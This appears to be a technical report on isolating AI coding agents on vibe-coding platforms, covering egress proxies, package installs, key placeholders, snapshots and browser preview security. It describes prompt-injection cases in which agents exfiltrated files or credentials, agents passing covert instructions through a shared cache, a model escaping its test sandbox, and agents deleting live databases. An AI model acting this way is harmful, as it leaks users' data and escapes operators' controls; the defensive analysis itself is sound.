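A third party reported a flaw of this kind in Claude Cowork to Anthropic. The network filter on Cowork's virtual machine allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers because the product can't work without them. In the reported attack, a malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions, read the user's other files and uploaded them to that account. The virtual machine itself worked as designed, but the filter allowed the upload because it checked only the destination.

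### Three conditions for theft

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, reads content an attacker may have written, and can communicate with the outside world. He attributes the danger to language models following instructions wherever they find them. He lists 17 cases in products such as ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route for sending data out.

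Removing any one of the conditions prevents the theft. If the to-do list's sandbox contains only invented tasks, a thief gets nothing of value. If everything the agent reads and installs is trustworthy, nobody tells it to steal. If the sandbox blocks outgoing data, the code can still collect every task in the database but can't send them to the thief.

A vibe-coding platform can do little to avoid untrusted content, because nearly every build brings in web pages, error logs and packages, but it can restrict access to private data and external communication. Podala Narasimha cites a version of the rule from Meta that groups making changes with communicating externally. The addition matters because code with no network connection can still delete every task.

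Training the model to refuse helps, but it isn't enough. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that looked like routine work but also told Claude Code to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so the model had little reason to suspect it. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network traffic would have stopped the attack. Some products claim to catch 95 percent of attacks, but Willison calls that a failing grade in web security.

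### From no network to a filtering proxy

The simplest way to control egress, the network traffic that leaves a sandbox, is to block it. Code without a network can still edit files, run calculations and pass most tests, but it can't install packages or try out a payment service. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training an AI model, describes switching off the network wherever possible, with exceptions for tasks that had to download packages or other models. Such limits also protect outsiders. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its test sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

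The next option is an allowlist of domains. This is hard to enforce because a program connects to a numerical address, and the kernel doesn't see which domain the address came from. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' actions, points out that installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker look the same at this level, because both are encrypted connections to some address on port 443. Listing the numerical addresses works poorly, since large services change them often. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a design for AI agents in healthcare, reports this problem and the difficulty of managing temporary exceptions. The filter therefore has to work with domain names.

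A domain allowlist breaks tasks that need domains its author didn't foresee. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how restrictions affected 12 coding agents, each on 89 command-line tasks. The agents worked with no limits, then without root, then under a strict policy that added a 205-domain allowlist, mostly read-only files and tighter privileges. Compared with no limits, the strict policy lowered the agents' success rates by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and raised their cost per task by 16 to 167 percent.

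The allowlist probably caused only a small part of this loss. On the 82 tasks that remained possible under the strict policy, average success fell from 72.5 to 66.9 percent when the agents lost root, then to 65.1 percent when the other limits were added. The allowlist alone made only one task impossible. It did waste effort, though, because agents kept trying after they were refused. Runs that hit the network limit met 10.5 refusals on average. The experiment measured how the restrictions affected the agents' work, but didn't test whether they would stop an attack.

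An allowlist also permits everything an approved domain offers, including access to an attacker's account there, as in the Cowork case. Anthropic now thinks of each entry as a grant of capabilities, which is a better description than "safe destination".

A filtering proxy, a program that receives the sandbox's requests and passes on those it accepts, can make finer distinctions. In AgentBouncer, a rule on system calls first blocks every connection except those to the proxy and to programs in the same environment. The proxy then examines each request's method (roughly, whether it reads or sends), full web address and contents. *Avalon-M1* describes a similar proxy that can allow downloads from one part of a site and refuse uploads to the same site. When this proxy refuses a request, it returns the reason, so the tool that made the request fails at once instead of hanging. Its audit mode records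 what a new policy would block, without blocking it.

The proxy has to decrypt encrypted requests to read them, which programs normally treat as an attack. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes getting around this by installing the proxy's own certificate authority in the sandbox and configuring the common package managers to trust it. Programs that accept only a particular certificate will still fail. Many secrets also pass through the proxy in readable form.

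Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy accepts requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry that machine's own session token, so an attacker's key no longer works. A platform that gives its agent root access should run such a proxy on the host, out of the agent's reach.

Proxies are often newer and less tested than the sandboxes around them. Anthropic reports that its virtual machines and gVisor held up while its custom proxy failed, and Vercel Sandbox has also had a flaw in its network filter. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found that some agents had basic network filtering in May 2026, but many had none. Research on egress control is also limited. Only one of the 39 papers in Rashidi's survey is mainly about it.

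### Package installation

Installing packages is the hardest case because it needs network access and brings in third-party code. For most of its history, npm, the usual package manager for JavaScript, has run packages' install scripts automatically. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) notes that only 2.2 percent of packages declare such scripts, but that installing an average package means implicitly trusting 79 others.

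An agent can bring in bad code by installing packages from an untrusted registry. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) tested seven models in four agent programs and found that they did this almost unconditionally when a project's setup instructions told them to. An egress allowlist works well against this because it can permit one registry and block the rest.

Restricting downloads to an approved registry doesn't help when the bad package is on that registry, for instance under a name that models tend to invent. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 about 40,000 programming questions each. Between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned didn't exist. For JavaScript, the language of most web apps, the range was 1.7 to 2.9 percent. All five models had 104 invented names in common.

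When a model invents a package name, the installation usually fails and the agent tries something else. Churilov found that someone had registered about 1 percent of the invented names within six months. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. The risk in a single build is therefore small, but it adds up on a large platform that runs many builds.

Attackers can also take over legitimate, popular packages, so an agent can make a sensible choice and still install malicious code. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* reports that in August 2026 a worm (a program that spreads by itself) got into more than 400 npm packages after attackers compromised the maintainer of keyv, a storage library with over 600 million downloads a month.

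Package managers have responded by changing their defaults. npm v12, released on July 8, 2026, doesn't run packages' install scripts unless the project explicitly allows them (GitHub, *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, 2026; Gooding, *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, 2026). pnpm, a rival package manager, made the same change in January 2025. Robert adds that since April 2026 pnpm has also refused by default to install any version less than 24 hours old, which gives others time to discover malware. npm has the same feature but leaves it off by default.

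These defaults have gaps. Some harmless packages need to compile code during installation, and npm now blocks that too until someone allows it. On a vibe-coding platform, the agent may be the one to allow it, since it can edit the project's settings, so the platform should keep the list of allowed scripts outside the workspace. According to GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026), packages fetched directly from Git repositories could run code during installation even with scripts turned off, and GitHub introduced a setting to block them. A malicious package can also run its code later, when the app starts and imports it.

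It is safest to install packages in a separate step, in a sandbox that can reach the registry but contains no secrets or user data. *Avalon-M1* describes changing a sandbox's network policy after setup and waiting for the new policy to take effect before the agent runs its first command. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes redirecting package requests to internal copies of a registry, which can be frozen at a chosen date. Sandboxes shouldn't be able to write to these copies, because agents could use them to communicate. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), describes agents in separate sandboxes that left instructions for one another in a shared package cache.

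### Keys that stay outside

Unit 42 reports that the first Shai-Hulud worm used a malicious install script to search environment variables and configuration files for GitHub tokens and cloud keys, and sent what it found to the attackers. Many apps keep their keys in those places. An audit in *Caging the Agents* found 12 API keys (strings that identify a program to an online service) in one shell configuration file.

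A credential proxy keeps the keys out of the sandbox. With Deno Sandbox, a hosted service that Willison describes, the platform supplies a key and names the host that may receive it. Inside the sandbox, the environment variable that would normally hold the key contains a placeholder, so a script that copies every environment variable doesn't get the key. The to-do list's code puts the placeholder in its request to the email service, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real key only if the request is going to the named host.

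Fly, a hosting company, has a tool that works the same way. Willison included key replacement in the sandboxes he released in November 2026. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* says the cloud version of Claude Code keeps the credentials for the user's code repository outside the sandbox.

The proxy stops code from stealing the key, but the code can still use it while running. If the email key can send messages to anyone, malicious code can send spam through the proxy. The key's permissions therefore have to be narrow. Podala Narasimha recommends short-lived tokens that only one service accepts. When an agent acts for a user, he recommends that it exchange the user's token for a weaker one that names both of them, so that the service allows only what both the user and the agent may do. Claude Cowork's virtual machine gets a limited token for each session, which Anthropic can revoke without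 affecting the user's other access.

Expiry also addresses what Rashidi's survey calls lingering authority, where a permission granted for one subtask stays valid after the subtask ends. An agent that needs to send one test email should lose the right to send email once the test is over.

### Development data and production data

Agents have deleted live databases, and a credential proxy wouldn't have prevented it if the agents had permission to delete. The usual protection is to give the agent full access to a development database of invented records and let only the published app reach the production database, which holds the real ones.

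For the to-do list, this lets the agent rename a column, break everything and start again while real users keep using the app. It also keeps private data out of the sandbox, so a malicious package that runs during the build can read only made-up tasks. Cloudflare's design gives each app a database that no other app can reach. This separates customers from each other but doesn't separate a customer's experiments from their live data, so a platform needs both kinds of separation.

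This separation can hide faults that appear only with real data, such as a task whose title contains an unexpected character. A platform could give the agent a copy of the data with personal details removed, or read-only access to a few records. Anthropic argues that companies can deploy an agent far more widely if it can only read a database. But read access to real records restores one of Willison's conditions, so the agent should not have unrestricted outbound access while it can read them.

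### Short sessions, snapshots and undo

Podala Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for every session, because a reused one can pass files or planted instructions from one user to the next. A new sandbox also helps when the same user returns, since it removes anything a bad package left running. But the project has to be kept between sessions, so any malicious code in it remains.

Within a session, a snapshot lets the platform return to an earlier state. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves only what has changed. To save the files, the system freezes the layer that holds recent changes and puts an empty one on top. To save the running program, it makes a frozen copy of the process. To restore an earlier state, it switches back to the older layers and resumes a frozen copy.

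Dong and colleagues replayed recorded attempts to fix bugs in Python projects, using a Firecracker microVM with four virtual processors and 8 GB of memory on a 96-core server. Saving a snapshot took 10.83 milliseconds, all of it while the agent was waiting for the model's reply, and restoring one took 1.86 milliseconds on average. On the same work, E2B's software, which saves the whole virtual machine, took about 1.07 seconds to save and 0.42 seconds to restore. A person who clicks "undo" would hardly notice the difference, but it adds up if the platform takes a snapshot before every command.

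DeltaBox restores the process and the project's files, but not the guest kernel or files elsewhere in the virtual machine. That is enough to undo a mistake, but after a suspected attack, deleting the whole sandbox is safer.

Transactional sandboxing borrows an idea from databases, where a group of changes either succeeds completely or leaves no trace. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a prototype that blocks commands on a denylist, runs harmless ones directly, and copies the workspace before running any others. If a command ends with an error, the prototype restores the copy. In Yan's tests, with a very small model and a 250 MB project, it blocked all 20 destructive commands and reversed all 20 failures. But the blocked commands were already on its denylist, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle destructive commands missing from the list.

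Yan reports a slowdown of 14.5 percent, but his timings for an installation, 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it, give about 39 percent. A more serious limit is that the prototype restores files only after an error. It treats a malicious package that installs without an error as a success, and does the same for a command that deletes the wrong folder.

Neither system can reverse a request to an outside service. The platform would have to send a second request to cancel the first, such as a refund for a mistaken charge, but no request can undo the theft of customers' addresses.

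### An access policy for a web shop

Suppose a user asks a platform for a shop that sells bowls, takes card payments and stores orders in a database. The policy below combines the measures above. It is for a platform that runs the agent's control loop outside the sandbox, as in Willison's design, so the sandbox doesn't need to contact the AI model.

| Resource | While installing packages | While building and previewing | In the live shop |
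|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Read and write in the workspace | Read and write in the workspace | Read-only copy of the published version |
| Package registry | Downloads from the platform's own copy; versions at least a day old; install scripts off unless the platform allows one | None | None |
| Payment service | None | Test mode only: create a checkout and read its status | Create a checkout and read its status; no refunds, payouts or customer lists |
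| Database | None | Development database with invented customers; full access | Production database: read products, add orders, update stock, look up one order by its private code; no deletions or changes to tables |
| Keys | None | Placeholders for test keys that expire with the session | Placeholders for live keys with only the rights above |
| All other addresses | Blocked, including the platform's internal network | Blocked | Blocked |
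| Incoming connections | None | The owner's preview | Customers, and payment notices after the platform has verified the sender |
| Lifetime and undo | Delete the sandbox after copying out the packages | Snapshot before each request to the agent; delete at the end of the session | Keep the previous version ready; back up the database every day and before any change to its tables |

The proxy must reject any request to the payment company that carries a key other than its own placeholder. Otherwise malicious code could send order details to an attacker's account at the same company, as the Cowork attack used an attacker's account at Anthropic. Customers type their card numbers on the payment company's page, so the shop's code never handles them. The owner issues refunds by logging in to the payment company directly.

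Changes to the production tables need special care, and the shop will eventually need a new column. The agent can write the change and test it on the development database. If the change only adds something, the platform then backs up the production database and applies the change there. Asking the owner to approve riskier changes would do little good, because few shop owners can judge a database command. Anthropic advises setting a fixed boundary wherever approval takes expertise that the typical user doesn't have.

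This policy will annoy some owners. The shop can't retrieve a delivery company's prices until the platform adds that company to the list, and the agent can't download a new package during a build without returning to the installation step. A platform can make both steps easy, as long as the code in the sandbox can't grant itself permission.

With these rules, a malicious package can't access any keys or customer data during installation, and can access only test data during the build. In the live shop, it can read each new order as the customer places it. It can't contact an outside server, but the shop answers requests from anyone on the internet, so an attacker could visit it like a customer and receive stolen orders in the reply. The narrow database account limits this theft to orders placed while the malicious code is running, since the code can't list old ones. The package may also add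 code to the shop's pages, which runs in customers' browsers, where the sandbox's egress rules don't apply.

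## Live preview: showing untrusted code in the user's browser

The bowl shop's code usually first runs in a browser when the owner loads the live preview. The owner is logged in to the platform in that browser, and probably to email and a bank as well. A microVM in the cloud doesn't help much here, because it can contain the shop's server but not the scripts that draw the shop's pages, which have to run on the owner's device.

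Users need a preview they can interact with; a screenshot would be much safer, but they couldn't test a checkout with it. Cloudflare lists near-instant live previews among the things a vibe-coding platform needs, and users also want to click around, share the link with friends, and see their own products and orders. All of this gives generated code more ways to reach people. To make previews fast, the platform runs a development server, which has weaker defences than a finished site. To make them interactive, the browser has to run the generated scripts. A shared link may also work for strangers, and any script on the page can read the real orders it displays.

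### What the browser keeps apart

An origin is the combination of scheme (such as https), domain and port in a web address. Under the same-origin policy, the browser keeps separate storage for each origin and stops a script from one origin from reading pages from another. For example, a malicious website in one tab can't read the email open in another.

The policy has gaps that matter for previews. It mostly restricts reading, so a script can still send many kinds of request to other sites even when it can't read the replies. It doesn't restrict what a page looks like, so a malicious shop can display a convincing copy of the platform's login box and ask the owner to sign in again. The rules for cookies, the small records that keep people logged in, are also looser than those for origins. Browsers ignore the port when sending cookies, so apps on different ports of the same laptop can receive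 each other's. A site can also set a cookie for its whole domain, which the browser then sends to every subdomain.

### The bowl shop at two addresses

Suppose the editor is at builder.example and shows the preview in an iframe, an element that displays one web page inside another. If the platform serves the preview from builder.example/preview/bowls, the two pages have the same origin. A malicious script that one of the shop's packages has added to the preview can then read the token that keeps the owner logged in to the platform, if the editor keeps that token in the browser's storage. With the token, an attacker can open and change all the owner's projects.

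The iframe's sandbox attribute is meant to prevent this. According to WHATWG's *The iframe element*, part of the standard that defines HTML, the attribute by default blocks scripts and forms and gives the page an opaque origin, which matches no other origin. Keywords lift individual restrictions. A preview needs scripts, so the platform adds allow-scripts. The shop's script can then run, but it can't read the token because its origin is still opaque.

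The shop breaks because a page with an opaque origin can't use cookies or the browser's local storage to remember a customer's basket or keep the customer logged in. The isolation also works in both directions. Rogers describes how a browser blocks the surrounding page from looking inside such a frame, which makes it harder to build an editor where the user can click on a heading and change it.

Adding allow-same-origin solves both problems, but it restores the preview's real origin, which at this address is the editor's origin. The malicious script can then read the token again. As WHATWG warns, it can also remove the sandbox attribute and reload itself, which removes all the other restrictions.

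Open WebUI, a self-hosted platform for chatting with AI models, had this flaw. It served files from a terminal under its own origin and previewed them in a frame with both keywords. An attacker who had an account with access to the terminal server could use a script in a previewed file to take over the account of whoever opened it (GitLab's *CVE-2026-70486* (2026); a CVE number identifies a publicly reported flaw). NVD's *CVE-2026-70486* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, adds that the attacker might have been able to run code on the server if the victim was an administrator.

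Version 0.11.0 fixed the file preview, but the preview of running apps had the same two keywords and the same problem until version 0.11.1, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-87995* (2026). Both keywords also appeared in the view that displays HTML from a chat (OSV's *CVE-2026-45303* (2026)) and in content embedded in the model's replies, where a shared chat link could spread the attack (GitLab's *CVE-2026-26193* (2026)). We can't infer from four cases in one product how common the mistake is elsewhere, but they suggest that fixing it in one place is not enough, because each new kind of preview gives developers the same reason to add both keywords.

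Now suppose the platform serves the preview from bowls.previews.example, on a domain it uses for nothing else. The preview and the editor then have different origins, whatever the sandbox attribute allows. The platform can safely use both `allow-scripts` and `allow-same-origin`, because the preview gets back only the shop's own origin. The basket works, and the script can't read the editor's token.

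WHATWG gives another reason to use a separate domain. The sandbox attribute applies only inside the frame, and an attacker may persuade the owner to open the preview directly in a tab. If the preview shared the editor's origin, its script would then run there with no sandbox, but a separate domain would still confine it to the shop's origin. The attribute remains useful on a separate domain because it can block pop-ups and stop the preview from replacing the whole editor page with a fake one.

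Each project should have its own subdomain, because projects that share an origin can read each other's stored data. *Deploy your own AI vibe coding platform* (Singh, Kankani and Kozlov) describes this arrangement in VibeSDK, Cloudflare's open-source vibe-coding platform. Putting the previews on subdomains of the editor's own domain would be less safe, because browsers can share cookies between a domain and its subdomains.

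Developers can also check for the mistake automatically with Biome, a tool that finds common code errors. Its experimental rule *noUnsafeIframeSandbox* flags any frame with both keywords. The warning is correct only if the embedded page shares the editor's origin, so it would be a false alarm for the second address. The rule still seems worth using because it could catch a hard-coded pair like Open WebUI's.

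A separate domain creates its own problems. Browsers treat a preview embedded in the editor's page as a third party, so it can fail for the many people who block third-party cookies and storage to avoid advertising trackers. StackBlitz's *Configuring your browser to run WebContainers* recommends that affected users make exceptions for all its project domains rather than for one project at a time, because a project's exact domain can change between sessions. A changing address also breaks sign-in through Google and similar accounts, because these services send people back only to addresses that the app's owner has registered in advance.

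### Outside services and messages to the editor

Even a well-isolated preview can send out whatever it can see, such as the names and addresses that testers type into the checkout. A Content Security Policy (CSP) can limit this in the browser, much as egress rules do in the sandbox. It lists where the page may load scripts and images from and where it may connect, and the browser enforces it. Platforms usually send the policy from the server, separately from the page's content. Willison found that they can also write it at the top of a framed page, and that the browser still enforces it even if untrusted scripts further down try to change it.

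A strict policy breaks every outside service the shop needs, such as a map or a payment form. In May 2026, Willison (2026) built an experimental preview that reports each blocked address to the surrounding page, which asks the user whether to allow it and then reloads the preview. This could work well when the user recognises the service. A shop owner who has just asked for a map can probably approve a map company's address, but many services use technical addresses that the owner wouldn't recognise.

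CSP also doesn't stop a page from sending out stolen data by navigating to an address that contains it. The editor's own policy can limit which addresses its frames may show, but that doesn't restrict a preview opened in its own tab.

The preview and the editor still have to exchange some information, such as error reports. They can do this with postMessage, a browser function that lets pages from different origins send each other messages. The editor must check which frame a message came from and treat the contents as data, never as part of its own page. Checking the sender's origin isn't enough if the frame has an opaque origin, because the browser reports every such origin as "null".

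Parameter Labs found a flaw of this kind in ChatGPT's HTML previews. ChatGPT shows pages written by the model in sandboxed frames, but the main page accepted certain messages from any of these frames and inserted their contents into itself. ChatGPT's CSP blocked most scripts inserted this way, but it trusted a few outside domains, and an attacker could get a script through one of them. According to Willison, an attacker could have stolen private data from a signed-in user who opened a malicious share link, or acted in their name. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid a $5,000 reward, which Willison thought was rather low.

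The editor can check messages by accepting only a short list of message types from one known frame, and the shop's owner won't notice any difference. This doesn't fully protect the agent, because an error report in the right format can still contain a prompt injection. If strangers can open the preview, they may be able to supply one, for instance by typing instructions into a form that then fails. A platform can reduce this risk by sending the model only errors from the owner's own sessions, but it would then miss faults that only other people run into.

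### Running the whole app in a browser tab

In Chrome and other Chromium-based browsers, Bolt uses WebContainers to run the shop's server in the same browser that displays its pages. StackBlitz's *Introducing WebContainers* (2021) describes WebContainers as an operating system built on WebAssembly, with a virtual network.

The shop's server listens only on a port of this imitation network, so no real port opens on the laptop. The preview has its own domain, and the browser installs a Service Worker, a background script that can answer requests to that domain. When the shop's page requests the list of bowls, the Service Worker intercepts the request and passes it to the server in the tab. The server looks up the bowls and replies, and the Service Worker returns the reply to the page as if it had come from the internet.

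This design protects the laptop's files quite well. The install script that looked for an SSH key would search an imitation file system, which doesn't contain one. A web page can read a real folder only if the user grants access. The design also keeps other websites from contacting the development server through a port on the laptop.

StackBlitz claims that the code "cannot break out to your local machine". That holds only if the browser has no exploitable flaws, and browsers have many. Willison reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 20 to 30 a month in 2025, after it started using a more capable AI model to look for them. Firefox's other defences blocked many of the attacks that Mozilla's bug-finding system tried. A browser is still a strong sandbox, and it gets security updates without the owner having to understand sandboxing.

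Code in a browser tab also needs its own origin. Open WebUI ran Python in the browser under the platform's origin, so code saved in a chat could make requests with the login of anyone who clicked Run. Averlon's *CVE-2026-59214* reports that these requests could reach administrator-only functions and run code on the server until version 0.10.0 fixed this. WebContainers avoid the problem by running each project on a domain where the user has no platform login.

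The main disadvantage is limited compatibility. WebContainers can run JavaScript and WebAssembly, but they can't run native add-ons (parts of packages written in languages such as C++) unless someone has compiled them to WebAssembly (StackBlitz's *Troubleshooting*). Servers written in Python or PHP won't run either, according to Bolt's *Supported browsers*. The bowl shop can do without these, but a project that depends on a Python library for analysing data probably needs a cloud sandbox.

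WebContainers also run into problems in some browsers. According to StackBlitz's *Cross-Browser support with Cross-Origin isolation*, they rely on a type of shared memory that browsers make available only to pages isolated from other origins. This isolation can block images and scripts from outside sites. StackBlitz says that only Chromium-based browsers, such as Chrome and Edge, have enabled a mode that lets an isolated page load outside material freely. It also says that Brave's default privacy protection can leave a project stuck while it starts, and that Edge's strictest security setting turns off WebAssembly.

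In Safari, Bolt uses a hosted preview instead. The same shop may therefore run on the owner's laptop in Chrome and on a remote server in Safari. The two previews look much the same but carry different risks. The hosted preview is slower to update because Bolt has to generate a new one after every change, and meanwhile Bolt may warn that the preview is out of date.

### Preview links and forwarded ports

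A cloud preview must be reachable from the internet. Singh and colleagues show that VibeSDK starts the development server in the sandbox, exposes port 3000, and gives the user a public web address for the server. Within seconds, the user and anyone else who has the address can open the preview.

A long random address is hard to guess, but if someone forwards it or posts it in a public chat, anyone who gets the link can open the preview. The preview is also the version of the shop most likely to have serious bugs, such as an order page that shows one customer's purchases to another. Requiring a platform login keeps strangers out, but the owner's friends then need accounts, and the payment company's automatic notices need an exception to get through. A random link that expires after a day or two is probably good enough for a shop that contains only invented orders, but a login is worth the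 inconvenience if the orders are real.

Port forwarding connects a port inside the sandbox to one that the user's browser can reach, on the web or on the user's own laptop. Some programming tools forward a port automatically whenever a program starts listening on it. People who have never heard of ports then don't have to set one up, but the shop's development server may not be the only program listening. A build can also start a database or a debugging tool whose developers may have assumed that only programs on the same machine could connect. Automatic forwarding can therefore put a database with no password on a public address.

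The easiest safeguard is to forward only the port that the preview needs, as in VibeSDK's example. This breaks apps that use one port for their pages and another for their server, unless someone also forwards the second port or routes both through the first. A tool that forwards a port to the user's laptop should accept connections only from that laptop. Otherwise, anyone on the same Wi-Fi network may be able to open the preview.

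### Development servers that other websites can reach

A development server is built for a programmer working alone. It can show source code and detailed error messages, and it reloads the page over a connection that stays open. Vite and Next.js, two popular tools for building web apps, each include one, and researchers found flaws in both servers in 2025 and 2026. Attacks that use these flaws come from outside, so the generated code itself may be harmless.

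Suppose the owner uses a desktop builder such as Dyad, and the shop's Vite server is running while the owner reads the news in another tab. The server accepts connections only from the laptop, but the browser is on the laptop too, so a script on the news page can make the browser send requests to the server. The same-origin policy should at least stop the script from reading the replies.

Vite's default settings removed that protection by allowing any website to read the server's replies. Vite also failed to check which site was opening a WebSocket, a two-way connection. The server has to make this check because the same-origin policy doesn't restrict WebSockets. GitLab's *CVE-2025-24010* (2025) warns that the vulnerability affected people who had never exposed their server to a network. The maintainers fixed it in January 2025, in versions 6.0.9, 5.4.12 and 4.5.6.

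The fix can break cloud previews, most of which sit behind a reverse proxy, a server that passes on visitors' requests. Corgea's *Websites were able to send any requests to the development server*, a copy of the maintainers' advisory, says users of such a proxy may need to change their settings after upgrading. The platform should add its own preview domain to the list of permitted names. An agent given only an error message might instead permit every name, which would restore the preview but disable the check.

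A second Vite flaw, published in April 2026, let outsiders read any file on the machine that the development server could read. Vite limits which files the server will send, but one function available over the WebSocket skipped the check (GitLab's *CVE-2026-39363* (2026)). According to OSV's *GHSA-p9ff-h696-f583* (2026), this affected only servers deliberately exposed to the network with the WebSocket left on. A programmer working alone rarely exposes a server this way, but a cloud preview often has to so that traffic from outside the sandbox can reach it. Versions 8.0.5, 7.3.2 and 6.4.2 fixed the flaw.

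The data exposed by the April flaw depended on where the server ran. In a cloud sandbox without secrets, an outsider could have read the shop's code and some invented orders. On a laptop with no sandbox, the readable files could have included tax returns and SSH keys.

Next.js had a milder problem in May 2025. If a programmer visited a malicious web page while the development server was running, the page could read some of the app's source code. The maintainers fixed this in version 15.2.2 but made the fix optional because it could break some setups. GitLab's *CVE-2025-48068* (2025) explains that a project has to list its permitted origins in a setting called allowedDevOrigins before the protection takes effect. Most users of a vibe-coding platform will never see that setting, so the platform has to fill it in, preferably in the starter project it gives the agent.

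In March 2026, the maintainers reported a gap in this protection. The server could accept a connection whose origin was "null" even when a project had listed its permitted origins (GitLab's *CVE-2026-27977* (2026)). Sandboxed frames have that origin, so the server failed to check the origin of the untrusted pages that the sandbox attribute is supposed to contain. Version 16.1.7 applies the same check to "null" as to other origins. NVD's *CVE-2026-27977* (2026) notes that the flaw affected only development mode, and that projects without a list still accept connections from any origin.

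This fix may also affect legitimate previews. If a platform shows the shop in a frame with an opaque origin, the shop's own reload connection also has the origin "null", and the updated server may refuse it. Allowing "null" would let in every other sandboxed page too. It is better to give the preview its own domain and add that domain to the list.

The easiest safeguard against all of these flaws is for the platform to keep the development server up to date and restrict who can connect to it. Users can't be expected to follow security advisories for a program they don't know they are running. When someone wants to share the shop more widely, the platform can publish a finished copy and keep the development server for the owner. Visitors then won't see each change immediately, but most won't mind.

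### What each convenience costs

| Convenience | Main risk | Least costly safeguard | What the safeguard breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preview appears inside the editor | Generated scripts take over the user's account on the platform | A separate domain for each project, with a sandboxed iframe | Previews in browsers that block third-party storage; sign-in through outside accounts if the address changes |
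| The editor shows errors and lets the user click on parts of the page | A malicious message changes the editor or gives the agent instructions | Accept a few message types from one known frame; give the model only errors from the owner's sessions | Automatic repair of faults that only other visitors run into |
| The app uses maps, fonts and payment forms | Scripts send what they see to an attacker | A Content Security Policy that names the permitted services | Any new service until someone approves it |
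| The preview shows real data | Scripts and visitors can read customers' details | Invented records and test accounts | Tests that depend on real records |
| The whole app runs in the browser tab | A browser flaw, or code that shares the platform's origin | An up-to-date browser and a separate domain for each project | Previews under some strict browser settings (the design itself rules out Python, PHP and most native add-ons) |
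| Anyone with the link can open the preview | Strangers find bugs and data in an unfinished app | A random link that expires; a login if the data is real | Old links; with a login, visitors without accounts and automatic notices from other services |
| Ports open automatically | Databases and debugging tools become reachable | Forward only the preview's port | Apps that need a second port |
| The page reloads as soon as the code changes | Other websites or visitors read source code and files through the development server | Current versions and a list of permitted origins, both managed by the platform | Previews behind a proxy until the platform adds its domain to the list |

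## Deployed platforms: the isolation they chose and what it costs

While the bowl shop's owner keeps a cloud preview open, the platform has to keep a sandbox running for it. This costs very little for one shop, but when tens of thousands of people are building at once, the choice between a microVM, gVisor and a browser tab affects how many machines the platform has to rent.

Several companies have explained which isolation design they chose. Nearly all the figures below come from the platforms themselves, from companies that sell sandboxes, or from investors in those companies. All of them have an interest in making the products look fast and reliable.

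### One sandbox per open project at Lovable

The most detailed account is Kubernetes Podcast's *Agent Sandbox and Lovable, with Jonathan Grahl* (2026), an interview with the leader of Lovable's infrastructure team. Google makes the podcast and Lovable runs largely on Google's cloud, but Grahl is frank about what doesn't work, including one of Google's products.

When a user opens a project, Lovable gives it a pod, which is Kubernetes' unit for one or more containers that run together. gVisor separates the pod from the host. The pod fetches the project's files from Git, which stores every saved version of them. It then installs the packages with Bun, a faster alternative to npm and Node.js, and starts the app's services. The user's browser connects directly to the pod to show the live preview.

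Lovable can't replace the pod while the user is working, because the pod may hold changes that aren't in Git yet. The pod therefore keeps running until the user closes the browser, which may be five minutes or 24 hours later. Lovable saves the project after each successful request to the agent, and it keeps the chat history and the app's database outside the pod. A pod that restarts loses its unsaved state, so Lovable deletes it and can build a new one from Git.

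### Why Lovable prefers gVisor

Lovable started on Firecracker, and Grahl says it worked well, but he prefers gVisor, mainly because of memory. A sandbox can use 15 or 16 processor cores while installing packages and building the app, then need less than half of one afterwards, and its memory use also rises and falls. The host treats gVisor as a normal process, so it can take back memory that the sandbox no longer needs. A microVM tends to keep whatever memory its guest kernel has used. Grahl mentions ballooning, in which software inside the virtual machine returns memory to the host, but considers it a hack.

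Suppose a machine runs 100 sandboxes, each of which needs 4 GB during installation and 0.5 GB afterwards, and ten are installing at any moment. The host eventually needs 400 GB if it can't reclaim the memory freed after installation, but only 85 GB if it can.

In exchange, Lovable accepts slower file access. Bun saves time by keeping one shared copy of each package and giving each project a hard link to it, which is a second name for the same file. As Grahl understands it, gVisor writes the file twice instead. In the worst case, installing packages with Bun takes five times as long, though he doesn't give a typical figure. He says the companies Lovable works with keep improving gVisor's file handling.

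### Which company runs Lovable's sandboxes

Published accounts name three hosts for Lovable, and each was probably right at some point. Sacra's *Bolt's browser-native cost advantage*, an analysis for investors, says Lovable relies on Fly.io, which runs customers' code in Firecracker microVMs. This fits Grahl's remark that Lovable used Firecracker before he joined in August 2025.

Modal (2025), a company that rents out sandboxes, reports that Lovable turned to it before a promotional weekend in June 2025 because Lovable doubted that its existing supplier could cope. Users built an estimated 250,000 apps in 48 hours, and Modal ran more than a million sandboxes, with up to 20,000 running at once. By July, Modal was serving every session in which Lovable generated an app.

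Modal's sandboxes use gVisor (Catanzaro, 2026, *Behind the scenes of Modal sandboxes*), so Lovable's move from Firecracker to gVisor probably came with this change of supplier. Grahl also says the problem with Bun prevented Lovable from using gVisor when it began experimenting in August 2025. He presumably means on Lovable's own clusters, since Modal was already running its sandboxes.

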